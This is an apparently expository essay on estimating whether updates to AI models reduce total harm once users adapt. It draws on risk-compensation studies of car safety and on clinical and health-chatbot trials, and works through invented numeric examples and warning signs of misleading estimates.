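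Tests of unaided skill need supervision and many participants. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers later used screen recordings to prevent this. A hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22%. It could therefore judge its doctors as a group, but seldom individually.

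An assistant's error rate per answer doesn't show changes in what users hand over to it or which skills they keep. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives wrong answers 5% of the time both before and after an update. Doctors who used to ask it about side effects now ask about doses, and because they are out of practice, they miss 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. The error rate hasn't changed, but more wrong answers get past the doctors, and each can do more damage.

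## Calculating the net safety benefit

To find out whether an update to an assistant has made people safer, a developer has to compare total harm with and without the update, after users have adjusted.

### Choosing the harm and the comparison

The developer should start by deciding which harms count and who bears them. Advice about whether to see a doctor, for example, can cause harm by recommending too little care or too much. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that give such advice, cites a test on written cases in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. Rates like these depend heavily on how the cases are worded. A developer who counted only missed emergencies could get a perfect score by sending everyone to hospital, where people who didn't need care would lose hours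 and delay treatment for those who did.

The right comparison for an assistant depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to offer an assistant should compare it with having none. If the company already has one, it should compare the new version with the old. A health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot needs to know what patients would use instead. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Some would otherwise have called a nurse and others would have done nothing, so the same chatbot could make one person safer and another less safe.

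### Measuring each factor, then measuring again

The harm formula has four factors, and each needs its own measurement.

| Factor | How to measure it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | count them in the logs, and ask users how they did them before | ignoring tasks done outside the product |
| Share of outputs that are wrong | have experts grade a random sample of real outputs | reusing a benchmark score |
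| Share of wrong outputs accepted | plant errors, or find out what users did with the wrong outputs in the sample | using the overall acceptance rate |
| Loss per accepted error | trace what happened after users accepted errors | averaging over all errors, including those users caught |

The developer then has to repeat the measurements, because early behavior can be misleading. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied an assistant at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The assistant reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These reductions were larger after an initial period in which Penda worked to get clinicians to use the assistant.

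The clinicians also changed how they worked. The share of visits whose notes initially drew a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, a change that a one-week study would have missed. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as learning, but clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

Ideally, the developer would keep measuring until users' tasks and acceptance rates stopped changing. But new models arrive every couple of months, so that point may never come. Keeping a small random group on the old version for longer would at least let the developer continue comparing the two versions.

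### Which design answers which question

No single kind of study measures everything in the formula.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the model alone | errors on a fixed set of tasks | what users ask, accept and hand over |
| Trial with users | acceptance of right and wrong outputs | changes in tasks and habits over months |
| Randomized or staggered release | average net effect in real use | very rare harms, and people who stay out of the study |
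| Before-and-after records | trends in real use | whether the assistant caused them |
| Incident reports | how errors lead to harm | how often they do |

A large trial by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere shows that testing a model alone reveals little about the people using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

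The models did very well when they got the full written scenario, but much of that was lost once people were involved.

| Stage | A relevant condition appeared in |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full written scenario | 94.9% of cases |
| Model's messages to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | fewer than 34.5% |

People without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people assigned one. All the groups were about equally good at deciding what to do, choosing correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

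Information got lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. This rose only to 38.7% in participants' final answers, so participants were hardly able to pick out the good suggestions. When two people described the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one chatbot told its user to lie down in a dark room, while the other correctly recommended emergency care.

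Tests without real users did not predict these failures. In some scenarios, the models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but fewer than 20% of participants using the models succeeded. Simulated patients, played by a language model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores were unrelated to how hard real people found each scenario.

The trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so today's chatbots may do considerably better. Participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. The scoring measured accuracy rather than harm, so sending a person with a cold to hospital counted the same as keeping a person with a brain hemorrhage at home.

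The drop from 94.9% to below 34.5% occurred because the full written scenario was a poor substitute for what people type. Participants had not become careless in response to a better chatbot, so the drop isn't an offset. A developer should therefore use the model's answers to real users' messages to calculate the harm expected if users' behavior stayed the same.

Better design can recover some of the lost information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The versions that interviewed users about their symptoms were about 28% more accurate than the version that let users lead the conversation. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. They did not measure whether users acted on the advice, so their results help estimate the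 share of wrong outputs but not acceptance or loss.

### What road safety research gets wrong

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that policymakers can't use much of the research on car safety to answer the question they care about. Their critique covers crash tests, police reports of individual accidents, and death rates for whole states or countries. Winston also worked on the 2006 airbag study.

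Crash tests show how well a device protects people in a given crash, but not whether drivers with the device get into more crashes. Tests of a model alone have the same limit. But calculating an offset share requires an estimate of the direct effect, which crash tests supply, so Maheshri and Winston are too harsh in dismissing these tests as a basis for safety policy.

Police reports have a less obvious flaw, because they include only drivers who crashed. They can show that belted drivers are less likely to die in a crash, but not how many crashes belted drivers avoid or cause. The two fit together like this:

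chance of serious harm = chance of an incident × chance that an incident is serious

Suppose a developer receives 100 complaints about an old assistant, 20 of them involving serious harm, and 300 about the new one, 30 of them serious. The share of complaints that are serious has halved, but the number of people seriously harmed has risen by half. The complaints also leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

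Cameras inside cars also record trips without crashes, but Maheshri and Winston object that drivers may behave differently when watched, and that people who agree to constant monitoring are unlikely to be the riskiest drivers. A developer has both problems if it studies only users who agree to share their logs.

Studies that use state death rates don't select drivers by whether they crashed. American states passed seat belt laws in different years, so researchers could compare changes in states that had just passed one with changes in states that had not. Maheshri and Winston consider this the most credible design. But it can't show which groups benefited, such as teenagers or poorer drivers, unless someone has recorded deaths separately for each group. It also requires a change that reached different places at different times.

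They report that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60% according to crash tests and police data, but by only about 10% according to the state comparisons. They take the gap as evidence of bias in studies that ignore drivers' behavior. But the gap doesn't measure how much drivers compensate, because a crash test concerns one person in one crash, whereas a state's death rate includes pedestrians, and a belt law may mostly persuade careful drivers who seldom crash anyway. Cohen and Einav's study, one of the state comparisons they rely on, found no significant compensation.

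### Who adopts an assistant, and how it changes them

People who choose a safer product may already be more or less careful than those who don't. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, separate this "recruitment effect" from the product's effect on behavior. For example, drivers who especially dread a crash tend to drive carefully and buy good brakes, but drivers who find it tiresome to be careful may also buy them to compensate.

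Suppose careful lawyers lose 2 units a year to errors with an old assistant and 3 with a new one, because they are less careful with the new one. Careless lawyers lose 10 with the old assistant and 12 with the new one. If only the careful lawyers switch, users of the new assistant lose 3 units each and users of the old one lose 10. Comparing these users suggests that the new assistant cuts harm by 70%, although both groups would lose more with it than with the old one.

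Hoy and colleagues examined about 2.4 million Taiwanese insurance records from 2011 and 2012. Other people filed fewer injury claims against drivers whose cars had better airbags and brakes, which suggests that safer drivers chose the better equipment. To remove this effect, the researchers compared each person's claims before and after a change of car, using the 17,002 people who changed cars between the two years.

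Airbags are an especially useful test of risk compensation because they don't prevent collisions, so any change in claims should come from how people drive. When people moved to a car with worse airbags, their claims were less likely to increase, as the theory predicts. But when people moved to better airbags, their claims were not significantly more likely to increase. Only 5.5% of the group, or roughly 900 people, got worse airbags, and few drivers have a claim in any year, so the evidence for compensation is weak.

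People who got better brakes were more likely to have fewer claims. This could be a real benefit, but following the same people doesn't remove every kind of selection. Someone who had a bad crash in 2011 might buy a safer car because of it, and would probably have had fewer claims in 2012 in any car. Likewise, a lawyer who switches assistants after an embarrassing error will probably have a better year whichever one she picks.

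A developer can apply the logic of the airbag comparison in a deliberate experiment. If two random groups of users get the same new model but only one is told that it makes fewer errors, any difference between the groups comes from being told. Comparing the group that wasn't told with a third group that stays on the old model would show the effect of the model itself.

### Randomized and staggered releases

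Random assignment removes the recruitment effect only if people stay in the study. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. It found that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial because of self-selection. Among developers from an earlier study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain could be much higher among the missing developers and tasks. In a trial of harm, the missing people could be those who rely on the assistant most.

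A later randomized trial measured the Kenyan assistant's effect on patients, and the result is much less impressive than the drop in clinical errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the assistant and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

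Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the assistant lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which had 329 assisted patients and only 24 unassisted ones.

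The assistant did improve the clinicians' notes. Experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Better notes may lead to better health, but an assistant that prompts people to write more complete notes will improve the notes whether or not patients benefit.

Underreliance may also have limited the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in 28.4% of cases.

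A very large trial could settle the question. Detecting a drop in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.7% would take about 32,000 patients in each group, even if every patient had a different clinician. For deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients. The clinicians in their study also worked side by side, so those without the assistant could pick up habits from those with it, which would make the groups look more alike.

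Developers of popular assistants have an advantage over hospitals because they can reach 100,000 people in a day. They can release a new version to some organizations a few months before others, choosing the order at random, so that colleagues who share work all have the same version. However, they usually have no record of harm. The logs of a law firm's assistant may include every citation it produced but not what happened in court.

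Before-and-after records are the cheapest option, but they are also the hardest to interpret because other things can change at the same time. Polish doctors found fewer adenomas after they began using AI, but their workload had also jumped, which may have contributed to the drop. Such records are most useful when they can be compared with those of a group that went through the same period without the change.

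### A worked example

Suppose an old model handles 1,000 tasks a month and gets 10% of them wrong. Users accept 60% of the errors, and each accepted error does 10 units of harm. A new model gets only 5% of its tasks wrong. After a few months, users accept 80% of its errors and give it 1,200 tasks a month, and each accepted error does 12 units of harm.

| | Old model | New model, unchanged behavior | New model, actual behavior |
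|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors accepted | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Loss per accepted error | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Harm | 600 | 300 | 576 |

The developer expected to prevent 300 units of harm but prevented 24, so the offset share is 1 − 24/300, or 92%. Tasks and losses each rose by only a fifth and acceptance by a third, but together these changes in behavior almost doubled the harm.

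This calculation treats the 200 added tasks as having caused no harm before. If users previously did them without help, at an average harm of 0.7 units each, they already caused 140 units of harm. In that case, total harm fell from 740 to 576 units, a reduction of 164, and the offset share is about 45%. The table adds a case in which users previously asked a professional, at a harm of 0.1 units per task.

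| How users handled the 200 tasks before | Earlier harm from those tasks | Total saving | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't do them, with no harm | 0 | 24 | 92% |
| Asked a professional | 20 | 44 | 85% |
| Did them alone | 140 | 164 | 45% |

The model and its users are the same in every row. Someone who looks only at the assistant's logs will get the 92% figure, because the logs don't show what people did before bringing it a task. The usual remedy is to ask users about this, or to compare them with people who don't have the new version yet.

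The saving of 164 can hide an increase in harm on some tasks. Suppose each error on the original tasks still causes 10 units of harm, and the average rose to 12 only because each error on the added tasks causes 22. If error and acceptance rates are the same for both kinds of task, harm from the original tasks fell from 600 to 400, but harm from the added tasks rose from 140 to 176. Users were therefore safer doing the added tasks without the assistant, and the developer could raise the saving to 200 by persuading them to keep doing so.

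The result also depends on whose harm the developer counts. Suppose each error with the old model caused 10 units of loss, 8 to users and 2 to their clients, while each error with the new model causes 12, split evenly. Users' losses from the assistant fall from 480 to 288, which a survey of users would show as a 40% improvement, but their clients' losses rise from 120 to 288.

### How certain the result is

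These figures are invented. In practice, the developer would estimate them from samples, which would make them less exact. Suppose experts grade 1,000 outputs from each version, and researchers plant 100 errors in each to measure acceptance. Even if every other number is known exactly, the 95% interval around the saving of 164 would range from an increase in harm of about 58 to a reduction of about 386. If the expected saving of 300 is also exact, the offset share could be anywhere from −29% to 119%.

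With ten times as many graded outputs and planted errors, the interval narrows to between 94 and 234, which is enough to show that harm fell. If the true reduction in harm were only 24, the interval would run from −46 to 94, which is too wide to show whether harm fell. Most of the uncertainty about the new model comes from its error rate, because 1,000 of its outputs contain only about 50 errors.

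A larger sample doesn't help with the boundary. The difference between savings of 24 and 164 comes from what users did before, so the developer should report an interval for each plausible case rather than an average, which wouldn't be accurate for any of them.

### Safety and welfare

An assistant that doesn't make people safer may still be worth having because it saves them time. Suppose users of the old model spent 0.5 units' worth of time on each of 1,000 tasks and 2 units' worth on each of another 200 they did without it. With the new model, they spend 0.2 units' worth on each of the 1,200 tasks. The total value of the time they spend falls from 900 units to 240, a gain of 660, which is about four times the safety gain of 164.

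Adding the safety and welfare gains together can hide who is harmed. In the example with clients, users keep all the time they save while their clients' losses more than double. The developer should therefore report safety and welfare separately, with one figure for users and another for everyone else in each case.

The Kenyan trial found a small financial benefit but no clear safety benefit. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the assistant, and running the model cost about 4 cents. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of owning such a system is higher.

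Safety measures have drawbacks, and Maheshri and Winston complain that road safety studies often ignore them. Forty-nine American states had seat belt laws by 1995, but about a third of motorists still didn't buckle up. Maheshri and Winston infer that the bother of wearing a belt outweighed the benefit for these people, and that many early laws were ill-advised. But these motorists may have misjudged the risk, and a driver's death affects other people.

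When users skip a check that a developer wants them to make, they may value their time more than the protection, or they may not know how often the assistant is wrong. The developer could tell a random half of them the true error rate. If those users then check more often than the other half, a lack of information was part of the reason they skipped the check.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Some warning signs are visible without access to the data:

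- The forecast reduction in harm equals the reduction in the model's error rate, as if users wouldn't adapt.
- The "before" period was unusual. If it began just after a widely reported failure, users were probably checking more than they normally do.
- People who stopped using the assistant are missing from the later figures.
- An AI model graded the results. In the first Kenyan study, GPT-4.1 put the reduction in treatment errors at 22%, while physicians put it at 13%.
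- The developer built the assistant, chose the measure of harm and picked the comparison after seeing the results. Bean and colleagues published their plan for the trial with users in advance, which makes this much harder.
- A few heavy users account for most of the tasks, and nobody has checked whether the result holds without them.
- The report gives an offset share but not the change in harm.
- "No significant difference" has become "safe". The Kenyan trial found no sign that the assistant had harmed anyone, but it was too small to rule out rare, serious harm.
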